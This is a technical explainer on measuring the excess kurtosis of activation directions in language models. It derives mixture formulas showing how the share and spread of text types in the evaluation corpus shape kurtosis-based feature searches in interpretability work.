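# How the Evaluation Corpus Affects the Measured Kurtosis of Activation Directions

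## Kurtosis of a direction, and why it is used to find features

Researchers use the excess kurtosis of an activation direction to search a neural network's internal state for parts that a person can interpret. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is high when a quantity stays near its average almost all the time but occasionally departs far from it. The search for interpretable parts belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a network and how they relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field at length. Because excess kurtosis is averaged over a body of text, its value depends on the text as well as on the network.

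### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Activations in GPT-2 Small have 768 entries. Researchers still use this early OpenAI model because studying it takes little compute. An activation depends on the token at its position and all the tokens before it, so the word "bank" has a different activation after text about cheques than after text about rivers. Most of the measurements below concern the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to.

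A direction is a unit vector in the same space, and the projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, which gives one number per token position. Many researchers suspect that models represent properties of text, such as "this is a legal citation" or "this word is a verb", as directions, so that the projection is large where the property holds. They call such a property a feature. But a space of 768 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and almost all of them are meaningless. Finding the meaningful ones without knowing in advance what they mean requires a criterion that can be computed from the projections alone.

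### The definition, and a direction that is on or off

Run a body of text through the model (the evaluation corpus), collect activations at n token positions, and project each onto a direction v. Call the projections z₁, …, zₙ and their mean z̄. The excess kurtosis of v is

κ(v) = [ (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)⁴ ] / [ (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]² − 3

The numerator is the fourth central moment and the denominator is the squared variance. For a Gaussian distribution the ratio is 3, so subtracting 3 puts the Gaussian at zero. Some papers don't subtract the 3, so a kurtosis of 3 in those papers corresponds to κ = 0. Adding a constant to every projection, or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number, leaves κ unchanged, so κ depends only on the shape of the distribution. The fourth power makes it depend mostly on the extremes. In standardized units, a position one standard deviation from the mean adds 1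 to the sum, while a position ten standard deviations away adds 10,000.

Take the simplest selective direction there could be, one whose projection is 1 on a fraction p of token positions and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1−p). The fourth central moment is p(1−p)⁴ + (1−p)p⁴, which simplifies to p(1−p)[1 − 3p(1−p)]. Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

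κ = 1/(p(1−p)) − 6

If the direction is on at one position in 300, κ is about 295. For small p, κ is approximately 1/p − 6, which gives 294 here. The "on" positions then lie about 17 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of a million positions, practically the whole fourth moment comes from about 3,300 of them.

By this formula, the excess kurtosis is −2 at p = 0.5, the lowest value any distribution can have, and rises as the direction is on less often. It is about 5 when the direction is on at one position in ten, 95 at one in a hundred, and 995 at one in a thousand. It crosses zero at p ≈ 0.21, so a direction that is on for about a fifth of the text has an excess kurtosis near zero even though its distribution is far from Gaussian. A low κ therefore does not show that a direction is uninformative.

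### Why a heavy tail suggests a feature

An activation is roughly a sum of contributions from many features that are present at once. A random direction overlaps slightly with all of them and strongly with none, so its projection is a sum of many small effects, which is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. A direction aligned with one feature has a large projection at the few positions where that feature is present. At all other positions, the projection contains only the small effects of the other features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that interference from other active features should be about normal, so features ought to stand out by their heavy tails.

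Statisticians had made this argument for data of any kind decades earlier. Projection pursuit examines high-dimensional data through the low-dimensional projections that look least Gaussian. Diaconis and Salzman (2008), in *Projection pursuit for discrete data*, reason that most projections of most data sets are approximately Gaussian, so the projections special to a data set are those far from Gaussian. Their reasoning rests on a theorem that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published in 1984. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) restates it informally, saying that if many high-dimensional vectors are nearly equal in length and nearly orthogonal to one another, most one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian whatever structure the data have.

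Both halves of that condition matter, and language-model activations do not obviously meet either. According to *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011), the typical projection in the general case looks like a scale mixture of Gaussians, a blend of bell curves with the same centre and different widths. Such a blend has positive excess kurtosis. If some activations are much longer than others, then even a random direction has a heavy tail, and that tail is not evidence of a feature. This is one reason to divide each activation by its length before computing anything, a step called row normalization.

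According to *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, a projection sometimes looks nearly Gaussian for reasons other than the averaging effect in the theorem. A property that varies continuously over all text, such as formality, could well have a bell-shaped projection, and a search for high κ would miss it.

### Two ways of finding directions

Researchers have two main tools that bear on this, and only one of them looks for non-Gaussian projections on purpose.

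Independent component analysis (ICA) first centres the activations and whitens them, which means rescaling the space until the coordinates are uncorrelated and every direction has the same variance. After whitening, all directions have the same mean and variance, so any differences between them must lie in the higher moments. ICA then rotates the axes until the projections on them are as non-Gaussian as possible. It returns at most as many components as the space has dimensions.

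A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the network projects the activation onto every dictionary direction, adds a learned offset, and sets negative results to zero. It then sums the dictionary directions, using the results as weights. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of these weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This objective does not include kurtosis. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the space has dimensions. SAEs have been the standard tool for finding features for several years, and Barez and colleagues treat ICA as one of the alternatives.

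### Measurements on language models

The most direct evidence that feature-like directions have heavy tails comes from Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*. They worked with three models: GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each model they ran documents from Pile-10k, a small extract of a large public text collection named the Pile, cut every document off at 1,024 tokens, and sampled one million token positions uniformly at random. At each layer they recorded the residual-stream activations at those positions, with the preceding text in place, and row-normalized them. Then they computed κ for three families of directions on the same activations:

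- 32,768 random unit directions per layer, as a null comparison;
- the dictionary directions of publicly released SAEs;
- the directions that ICA found.

In all three models, random directions had excess kurtosis close to zero, SAE directions had higher values, and ICA directions had the highest. The ICA result is largely expected because ICA maximizes non-Gaussianity, though through a smoother function than the fourth power. The SAE result is more informative because the SAEs were not trained to find heavy-tailed directions. It would be expected if sparse features and heavy-tailed directions are largely the same thing.

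The random baseline shows what a direction looks like when nobody has searched for it, but ICA picks its directions by searching, and a search can find non-Gaussian projections even in pure noise. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) shows that such projections exist when the numbers of data points and dimensions grow together, but that all projections of structureless data are Gaussian when points vastly outnumber dimensions. A million activations in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions is about 1,300 points per dimension. Noise can still raise kurtosis at that ratio, because kurtosis is more sensitive to single points than the overall shape of the distribution is. If a direction points straight at one of M points of N-dimensional Gaussian noise, that point adds about N²/M to κ. With a million points, this is 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and about 5 for Gemma 2 2B, whose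 activations have 2,304 entries. These figures are calculated, not measured, and ICA's smoother objective is less drawn to single points than κ is. Still, they suggest that noise cannot explain a κ in the hundreds, while a κ of 2 or 3 in the larger models deserves some suspicion.

Many components have a kurtosis in the hundreds. The table lists a few that Liu and Han's annotators labelled, with the effective receptive field of each, which measures how much context the component needs. To compute it, Liu and Han took the component's strongest examples, fed the model only the last n tokens of each, for n from one to eleven, and noted the smallest n at which the component was again among the fifteen strongest, with the same sign.

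| Model and layer | Annotators' label | Tokens of context needed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | the word "after" | 1.0 | 298 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2 | the word "data" | 1 | 234 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, 23 | memorized string in a code snippet (low confidence) | 11+ | 184 |
| GPT-2 Small, 7 | scientific citation | 2.0 | 33 |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | gaming language | 3.2 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 24 | Turkish language | 1.2 | 28 |
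| Gemma 2 2B, 24 | immigration policy | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | cryptography and computer security | 4.4 | 5.4 |

If the "after" direction were always either fully on or fully off, its κ of 298 would mean that it was on at about one position in 303, but real directions are noisier. Across all components, κ was negatively correlated with the amount of context needed in every model (Spearman's rank correlation from −0.41 to −0.50). Directions with high κ tend to respond to narrow local triggers, such as a word or a short phrase, while directions for broad topics tend to have lower κ. The memorized code string is an exception.

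*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern in individual neurons. A neuron first takes the dot product of the (normalized) activation with its input weights and adds a constant. Shifting or rescaling a quantity doesn't change its kurtosis, so the kurtosis of that sum equals κ for the direction of the input weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point and looked for universal neurons, which have a close counterpart in the other models that responds to the same inputs. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons were universal, and these usually had a clear interpretation. Over 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set, the universal neurons had very high skew (a lopsided distribution) and very high kurtosis compared with others in their layer. The remaining neurons typically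 had skew near 0 and kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian.

Part of that contrast may come from the method. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons by the correlation of their values over the corpus, and a correlation, like a fourth moment, depends heavily on the positions with extreme values. Two neurons that both take extreme values on the same rare token will correlate strongly even if they have little else in common. The selection may therefore favour heavy tails to some extent, whether or not the neurons are interpretable.

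Cunningham and colleagues tested the link between kurtosis and interpretability directly and got a much weaker result. GPT-4 explained each SAE feature from text fragments that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the feature's values on other fragments. The interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. They then correlated these scores with the moments of each feature's activity. The text of the paper gives correlations of 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, but the table beside it gives 0.20 and 0.15. On either figure, kurtosis accounts for only about 2 to 6 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation for variance was 0.02, so the shape of the distribution seems to carry some information about interpretability that its spread does not. They measured activity after the SAE had set negative values to zero, which removes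 the variation among those values and changes the kurtosis, so the result is not strictly about κ of a direction.

Liu and Han suggest that this correlation arises because components with narrow triggers tend to have high κ and are also easy to label, since their top examples all display the trigger. They claim only a correlation, but if their explanation is right, some of the apparent link between kurtosis and interpretability is a link between kurtosis and ease of description, and a broad feature with a modest κ could matter just as much in the model.

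### Three quantities that share the name

The literature uses "kurtosis" for three different measurements on language models, and results about one do not carry over to the others. The κ of a direction is computed across token positions, with the direction held fixed.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used kurtosis to test whether the individual coordinates of the residual stream are special. They computed the kurtosis across the entries of the activation at each position and averaged it over many tokens. If the coordinates are not special, each feature points in a random direction, the entries should look Gaussian, and the kurtosis should be 3. In a 200-million-parameter model it was far above 3, and after a random rotation of the residual stream it fell to almost exactly 3. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a common training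 algorithm that adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate. This measurement can disagree completely with the kurtosis of a direction, which is taken across tokens. A coordinate with the same huge value at every position would raise the kurtosis of each activation's entries, but its projection would never vary and so would have no tails.

The third kind needs no activations. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, multiply a neuron's weight vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They then compute the excess kurtosis of the resulting scores. A high value means the neuron promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens much more strongly than the rest. Among neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts, the median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile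 of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. Their method, ROTATE, rotates a neuron's weight vector towards directions with higher vocabulary kurtosis to separate the concepts mixed together in it.

Avrahamy and colleagues call their method data-free because no text passes through the model. The kurtosis it measures doesn't depend on an evaluation corpus, but it does depend on the makeup of the vocabulary. The on/off formula applies here too, with p as the fraction of vocabulary entries that a neuron promotes. A neuron that promotes 50 tokens equally and ignores all others has a kurtosis of about 1,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries and about 5,100 in Gemma's 256,000. The vocabulary also affected Avrahamy and colleagues' search, which frequently converged on "glitch tokens", under-trained entries whose vectors have extreme lengths, so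 they mask out the known ones from the start.

Kurtosis across token positions is computed over a larger collection of values, and one that is easier to change. The sum in the definition of κ runs over the token positions in the corpus. Liu and Han used a million positions from Pile-10k, and Gurnee and colleagues used a hundred million from the Pile's test set. Whoever assembled those documents chose how much code, Turkish or court opinion to include. Suppose a direction took one value on Turkish tokens and another on all other tokens. Its κ would be 295 in a corpus with one Turkish token in 300, and −2 in a corpus that was half Turkish. In a corpus with no Turkish, it would have no variance, so its κ would be undefined. The model would be the same in all three cases, which raises the question of how much of a reported κ reflects the model and how much reflects the mixture of texts.

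## How the share of a rare text type sets the kurtosis

Real projections vary within each kind of text, so no direction takes one fixed value on Turkish and another everywhere else. The simplest model that allows for this variation is a location mixture, in which the corpus has two sources whose projections onto a direction have different means but the same spread. Suppose that a share p of the token positions comes from one source, and that projections within each source are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The separation δ is the distance between the two means, measured in within-source standard deviations.

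### Deriving the formula

Up to a constant, which has no effect on κ, each projection in this model is the sum of two independent parts:

z = δs + e

Here s is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and e is a standard Gaussian. Alashwali and Kent (2018), in *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection*, used a split of this kind to derive the kurtosis in a few lines. The derivation is short because fourth cumulants add. For a quantity X with mean m, the fourth cumulant is

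c₄(X) = E[(X − m)⁴] − 3(E[(X − m)²])²

where E denotes an average. Dividing c₄ by the squared variance gives κ. A Gaussian has a fourth cumulant of zero.

Fourth cumulants of independent quantities add. If X and Y are independent with mean zero and variances u and w, then E[(X + Y)⁴] = E[X⁴] + 6uw + E[Y⁴], because every term with an odd power averages to zero. The variance of the sum is u + w, and three times its square is 3u² + 6uw + 3w². Subtracting this from the fourth moment of the sum cancels the 6uw and leaves c₄(X) + c₄(Y). Fourth moments and κ don't add this way. Multiplying a quantity by δ multiplies its fourth cumulant by δ⁴.

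Now write b = p(1−p), which is the variance of s. The fourth central moment of s is b(1−3b), as in the on/off calculation, so its fourth cumulant is b(1−3b) − 3b² = b(1−6b). The Gaussian part adds 1 to the variance and nothing to the fourth cumulant. The sum therefore has fourth cumulant δ⁴b(1−6b) and variance 1 + bδ², and

κ = b(1 − 6b)δ⁴ / (1 + bδ²)²

The same formula can be written as a product:

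κ = (1/b − 6) × R², with R = bδ² / (1 + bδ²)

R is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the difference between the sources. The factor 1/b − 6 is the excess kurtosis of the noiseless on/off direction. Variation within the sources multiplies that value by R², which is below 1 and can be very small.

### What happens as the text gets rarer

The table works through the formula for δ = 10.

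| Share of the rare source | κ with no variation inside sources | Fraction of variance between sources (R) | κ at δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,995 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 995 | 9% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 95 | 50% | 23.5 |
| 5% | 15 | 83% | 10.3 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 90% | 4.1 |
| 25% | −0.7 | 95% | −0.6 |
| 50% | −2.0 | 96% | −1.8 |

When δ is very large, R is close to 1 and κ approaches 1/b − 6, so the on/off formula gives the kurtosis in the limit of perfectly separated sources. At a separation of 10, the formula is tolerably accurate for shares of 10 percent and above, but it is wrong by a factor of about 10,000 at a share of 0.01 percent.

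The sign of κ depends only on the share. R² is never negative, so κ is positive when b is below 1/6 and negative when b is above it. Solving p(1−p) = 1/6 gives p = (3 − √3)/6, or about 21 percent, so the on/off direction's threshold holds at any separation. A direction that separates code from prose with δ = 10 has a heavy tail and a κ of 23.5 if code makes up 1 percent of the corpus. If the share of code rises to a quarter, the direction has two humps and κ falls to −0.6. At a smaller separation the humps merge into one broad, flat hump, but κ is still negative. The formula is symmetric in p and 1−p, so κ becomes positive again when the share passes 79 percent and the other text is the rare one.

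Below 21 percent, making the text rarer raises κ only up to a point. Setting the derivative of κ with respect to b to zero gives a peak at

b = 1/(δ² + 12), where κ = δ⁴ / (4(δ² + 6))

For δ = 10, κ peaks at 23.6, when the rare source's share is 0.9 percent. As the share shrinks, the overall standard deviation falls, so the rare positions lie more standard deviations from the mean. This distance could grow indefinitely if the sources had no internal variation, but the overall standard deviation cannot fall below the within-source standard deviation, so the rare positions never lie more than δ standard deviations out. Once they are close to that limit, reducing the share further only removes extreme values, and κ falls. At shares far below the peak, κ is about pδ⁴, so halving the share halves κ. In the 0.01 percent row, a sample of a million contains 100 rare positions, all about ten standard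 deviations out, and together they raise κ by only 1.

| Separation δ | Share at which κ peaks | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.90% | 23.6 |
| 20 | 0.24% | 98.5 |
| 35 | 0.08% | 305 |

A text type that shifts the mean by three standard deviations cannot raise κ above 1.4 at any share, even though the shift would be obvious in separate plots of the two sources. At a separation of five standard deviations, the limit is 5.0, about what a single noise point could add to the κ of a direction in Gemma 2 2B.

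The peak also gives a lower bound on the separation needed to produce any reported κ. For large δ the peak is close to δ²/4 − 1.5, so δ must be at least about 2√(κ + 1.5). If the model held, the "after" component that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 Small, with a κ of 298, would need a separation of at least about 35, and the Turkish component in Gemma 2 2B, with a κ of 28, would need at least about 11.

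Every positive value of κ below the peak occurs at two shares, so a reported κ does not determine the share. If the Turkish direction had a separation of 15, a κ of 28 would fit a corpus with either 0.08 or 2.2 percent Turkish tokens. Adding a little Turkish text would raise κ in the first corpus and lower it in the second. These figures are calculated from the model, because Liu and Han did not report separations.

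The share p in the formula is the fraction of positions at which the projection shifts, which can be smaller than the source's share of the corpus. For example, a direction that responds only to a certain bracket in code might shift at one code token in ten. If code makes up 1 percent of the corpus, p is then 0.1 percent. Doubling code's share of the corpus doubles p, so the corpus still affects κ. But the 21 percent threshold applies to p, so this direction would have a positive κ even in a corpus made up entirely of code, where p would be 10 percent.

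### Why a search for extreme kurtosis finds sources

The share of the rare text type is the same along every direction, but the separation δ varies. It is the distance between the two sources' means along a direction, divided by the within-source standard deviation along that direction. Since R² grows with δ, a larger separation moves κ further from zero, upward when the share is below 21 percent and downward when it is between 21 and 79 percent. The direction with the largest separation therefore has the most extreme κ.

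Statisticians call that direction the linear discriminant. Projecting onto it lets them tell two such groups apart with the fewest errors, and they normally compute it from labelled data. Peña and Prieto (2001) showed that it can be recovered without labels by maximizing kurtosis when one group is small, or minimizing kurtosis when the groups are more balanced. They used this result to build a clustering procedure that projects the data onto directions of maximum and minimum kurtosis, sorts the projected values, and looks for gaps.

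The theorem implies that whether a search for high κ finds a given direction in the activations can depend on the corpus. Suppose a corpus is 99 percent English and 1 percent Turkish, and the activations have no other non-Gaussian structure. The search would return the direction that best separates Turkish from English. In an even mixture of the two languages, it would miss that direction, because the direction would have the lowest κ of all.

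Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit*, maximized the square of the excess kurtosis. Because the square is large at both extremes, they did not need to know in advance whether to maximize or minimize the kurtosis itself. They proved that the direction found this way converges to the linear discriminant as the sample grows, for every share except the two at which b = 1/6. At those shares κ is zero in every direction, so its square cannot distinguish the discriminant from any other direction.

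The kurtosis search is also less accurate across a wide range of shares around the blind spot. Radojičić and colleagues derived the factor by which the variance of its estimate exceeds that of a method with labels. The search needs roughly that many times as many observations to reach the same accuracy. At δ = 10, the factor is 1.2 when the rare source has a share of 1 percent or 50 percent, but about 32 at 25 percent and about 365 at 20 percent. The formula assumes independent observations, and token positions from the same document are not independent, so the number needed in practice could be higher.

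Radojičić and colleagues address this by adding skewness, which is about 1.3 at the 21 percent threshold with δ = 10, where κ is zero. Skewness is itself zero at a share of 50 percent, where the mixture is symmetric, so they maximize a weighted sum of squared skewness and squared excess kurtosis. In ten-dimensional simulations with 500 to 32,000 observations, each measure used alone did very badly near the shares where it is zero. They recommend a weight of 0.8 on skewness when the share is unknown, because it performed well enough overall.

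Virta, Nordhausen and Oja (2016), in *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components*, make the same argument about independent component analysis (ICA), where a method based on one measure treats any component that scores like a Gaussian on that measure as noise. They also credit Hyvärinen and Oja with introducing the absolute value of excess kurtosis as an ICA objective in 1997. An ICA algorithm with that objective can find a direction that splits the corpus evenly, but a researcher who then sorts the components by κ, largest first, will put that direction at the bottom of the list.

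### The same search as an outlier detector

*ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen, 2016) uses kurtosis to find small groups of defective parts in fields such as car and aircraft manufacturing, where at most about 2 percent of the items are plausibly faulty. Its method, invariant coordinate selection (ICS), compares the ordinary covariance matrix with one that weights each observation by its squared Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance is an observation's distance from the centre after allowing for the variances and correlations of the variables. ICS ranks directions by the ratio of weighted to ordinary variance.

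For a location mixture in N dimensions, this ratio is 1 + κ/(N + 2) along the discriminant and 1 along directions unrelated to the groups. The discriminant therefore has the largest ratio when the outlying group makes up less than 21 percent of the data and the smallest when it makes up more. The difference shrinks as N grows. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, a κ of 23.5 gives a ratio of 1.03.

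Archimbaud and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 1,000 simulated observations, 20 of them shifted. Using the Mahalanobis distance over all variables, the shifted points became harder to pick out as the number of variables rose from 6 to 25 and then 50, because the uninformative variables added noise to every distance. Distances computed only from the selected components separated the shifted points much more clearly. *ICS for complex data with application to outlier detection for density data* (2025) follows the same rule, taking the components with the largest ratios when outliers are few, and can use a normality test to decide how many to keep. Peña and Prieto's *Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation* (2007) searches for outliers along random directions as well as those that maximize or minimize kurtosis.

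The effect of the share also appears in real data. *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher Discriminant Subspace* (Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues, 2025) applied ICS to the scores of 23 athletes in the 2016 Olympic decathlon. Saluri, the lowest-ranked, stood out on the first component. Becquart and colleagues then added an artificial athlete with nearly the same scores, which raised the group's share from about 4 to 8 percent, and Saluri no longer stood out. A second near-copy raised the share to 12 percent, and the group then stood out on the last component. With so few athletes and ten events, the exact share at which the switch happened means little, but the theory predicts the move from the first component to the last.

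When high kurtosis reveals a small group of distant activations, an engineer treats the group as contamination, while an interpretability researcher treats it as a candidate feature. Kurtosis can't be used to tell which it is, because any small, distant group affects it in the same way.

### Several sources

A real corpus contains many sources. Peña, Prieto and Rendón (2017), in *Clustering Big Data by Extreme Kurtosis Projections*, extended the formula to any number of Gaussian sources with equal variance. In terms of cumulants, their result is

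κ = (v₄ − 3v₂²) / (σ² + v₂)²

where σ² is the variance within each source, and v₂ and v₄ are the variance and fourth central moment of the source means, weighted by share. This again equals the excess kurtosis of the means alone, multiplied by R². Peña and colleagues also proved that the directions of extreme kurtosis are combinations of the directions that would best separate the sources if the labels were known.

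They also showed that when sources fall into two well-separated clumps along a direction, that direction is close to a stationary point of kurtosis, where small rotations leave κ almost unchanged. κ then depends on the whole clump's share of the corpus. If code and mathematical notation both project to the same high value, and each makes up 12 percent of the corpus, they act as one source of 24 percent, which is enough to make κ negative, though 12 percent alone would not be.

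Sources on opposite sides of the bulk affect kurtosis differently from sources on one side. Archimbaud and colleagues analysed a large central group with two equal groups at the same distance δ on either side. If the outer groups have a combined share q, then κ = q(1 − 3q)δ⁴/(1 + qδ²)², which is positive when q is below 1/3 and negative when it is above. Becquart and colleagues restate the rule with 1/3 as the share of the central group, which does not match the derivation. With δ = 10 and a quarter of the corpus in the outer groups, κ is 0.9. Putting the same quarter on one side gives −0.6.

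The contributions of several sources to κ can also cancel. Becquart and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of the data sit at zero and two groups of one-sixth each lie on the same side. If one group is about 2.4 times as far from zero as the other, κ is exactly zero, even if the three groups are perfectly distinct. Exact cancellation should be rare because it requires particular combinations of shares and distances, but near-cancellation is enough to make a direction that separates the groups well look unremarkable.

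When the source means point in as many independent directions as possible, Becquart and colleagues computed that the ICS threshold falls from about 21 percent with two sources to about 18 percent with three, 14 with five and 8 with ten. These lower thresholds don't apply to the κ of every direction, because the ICS weights depend on distances in all directions. If one source stands apart along a direction and all the others share a mean, κ for that direction still crosses zero at about 21 percent.

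A kurtosis search may also find only part of the structure. Franceschini and Loperfido (2026), in *Some remarks on kurtosis projection pursuit for clustering*, note that the theory supporting the method covers two Gaussian groups with equal or proportional covariances. When there are more groups, heuristic arguments and limited empirical findings suggest that it tends to detect only two.

### When the sources are not equal Gaussians

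The model also assumes that projections within each source are Gaussian, and a feature that responds to particular words inside a source would break that assumption. Additivity shows what happens if both sources have the same variance and the same within-source kurtosis, κ_w. The fourth cumulant gains a term equal to κ_w, and the result is

κ = (1/b − 6)R² + κ_w(1 − R)²

The difference between the sources can obscure structure present in both. If a direction has a within-source kurtosis of 20, adding a source with a separation of 10 and a share of 5 percent lowers the overall κ to 10.9. The within-source structure supplies only 0.6 of that, and the mixture supplies the rest.

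Sources can differ in variance as well as in mean. For mixtures in which a single random quantity controls both, *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (Javed, 2026) splits the fourth cumulant into parts from the shift in mean, the change in variance, and their interaction. The change in variance can produce a heavy tail without any shift in mean. Archimbaud and colleagues show that in this case the outlying group appears on the first ICS components whatever its share, so the 21 percent threshold no longer applies.

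## Text types that differ in spread

In a scale mixture, the sources differ in variance. For example, projections onto some direction might have the same average in code as in prose but vary more widely in code, so most of the extreme values come from code. Such a difference can also affect random directions, so it can change the baseline kurtosis as well as the kurtosis of the candidate features.

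### Deriving the formula

Let a share p of the token positions come from a source whose projections have k times the variance of the rest. Take both means to be zero, the variance of the rest to be 1, and the projections within each source to be Gaussian. The overall variance is then 1 + p(k−1). A Gaussian with variance w has a fourth moment of 3w², so the overall fourth moment is 3[(1−p) + pk²]. Dividing this by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

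κ = 3p(1−p)(k−1)² / (1 + p(k−1))²

The product p(1−p)(k−1)² is the variance of the variance, which measures how much the spread differs between token positions. Javed gives the general form, κ = 3Var(W)/E(W)², where W is the variance at a position. The formula holds whether W takes two values or varies continuously.

This expression is never negative. A difference in mean lowers κ below zero when the sources are evenly balanced, but a difference in variance raises κ at every share. The peak is at

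p = 1/(k+1), where κ = 3(k−1)²/(4k)

When k = 9, meaning three times the standard deviation, κ peaks at a share of 10 percent. The overall variance there is 1.8, so κ = 3 × 0.09 × 64 / 1.8², or about 5.3. With the same k, κ is 1.6 at a share of 1 percent, 4.0 at 25 percent and 1.9 at 50 percent.

Very high κ values require very unequal spreads. For large k, the peak κ is about 0.75k − 1.5. A κ of 28, like that of the Turkish component in Gemma 2 2B, would therefore need one source to have about 39 times the variance of the other, or six times the standard deviation. The "after" component in GPT-2 Small, with a κ of 298, would need about 400 times the variance. A rare source that varies much less than the other has hardly any effect. With a 10 percent share and one-ninth of the other's variance, it gives a κ of only 0.3.

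### The effect on random directions

A source might have a larger spread along one direction because its activations are longer overall. If they are three times as long as those of the other sources and otherwise similar, their projections onto every direction have nine times the variance. Javed's result implies that κ is then the same in every direction, provided the sources have the same mean. If the source with longer activations makes up 10 percent of the corpus, κ would be 5.3 for a random direction and for any direction a researcher had found by searching.

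A shift in mean behaves differently because a random direction barely overlaps with it. In N dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, a separation of 10 along the shift becomes about 0.36 along a typical random direction. If the shifted text makes up 10 percent of the corpus, κ along that direction is below 0.001. The best aligned of 32,768 random directions would have a κ of about 0.15.

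The table compares these cases with a third, in which the source varies more along one direction only. The figures are calculated for 768 dimensions, where the source makes up 10 percent of the corpus and the rest has a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction.

| How the source differs | κ along the affected direction | κ of a typical random direction | κ along the affected direction after row normalization |
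|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as long in all directions | 5.3 | 5.3 | about 0 |
| Mean shifted by δ = 10 | 4.1 | about 0 | 3.9 |
| Nine times the variance along one direction | 5.3 | about 0 | 4.8 |

A raised random-direction baseline therefore indicates unequal lengths, and the size of the rise depends on the corpus. If the longer source grew from 1 to 10 percent of the text, the baseline would climb from 1.6 to 5.3 with no change in the model. A component with a κ of 6 would stand out against the first baseline but not the second. The baseline needs to be computed from the same activations as the candidates' κ, because a baseline from another corpus could be too high or too low.

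The sign is not perfectly reliable. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random projection mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. If a source shifts the mean strongly along one of these high-variance directions, the random baseline can rise even when lengths are equal. A low baseline does not rule out the cases in the second and third rows of the table.

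### How unequal activation lengths are

Moderate variation in the lengths has only a small effect on κ. For a small coefficient of variation c (the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean), Javed's formula gives a κ of roughly 12c² in every direction. A c of 0.1 adds about 0.12 to κ, and a c of 0.3 adds about 1.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured this coefficient at the last token of prompts from several corpora. Activation lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more at most layers of Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva tentatively attribute this to where Gemma applies its internal normalization. The same mixture of texts could therefore raise the random baseline more in one model family than in another. The extreme case is the very large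 activations at a few token positions, which Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in 20 of 24 recent open models in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*.

Activation length also differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recorded activations while Qwen3-32B answered questions in 31 languages. At layer 32, the average length ran from 123.2 for Greek to 183.8 for Chinese, a ratio of 1.49 in length and 2.2 in variance. Under the scale-mixture formula, this difference would produce a κ of at most 0.5 in a corpus of only Greek and Chinese, reached when 31 percent of the tokens were Chinese. These averages leave out the variation among tokens of one language, so the total effect of length could be larger. But the gap between the two averages is much too small to explain a κ in the tens.

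### What row normalization removes and leaves

Row normalization rescales every activation to length 1, which removes differences in length between sources and between positions within a source. Differences in mean remain, because rescaling doesn't change an activation's direction. A source's extra variance along particular directions also remains, except for its effect on length.

Dividing by length also shrinks a strong feature's projection, because the feature lengthens the activations in which it is present. Under the table's assumptions, a feature 20 standard deviations from the mean would be about 16 from it after the division. Projections onto all other directions shrink at the same positions, which creates a weak scale mixture where there was none. If a feature doubled the length at a tenth of the positions, the other directions would gain a κ of about 0.2.

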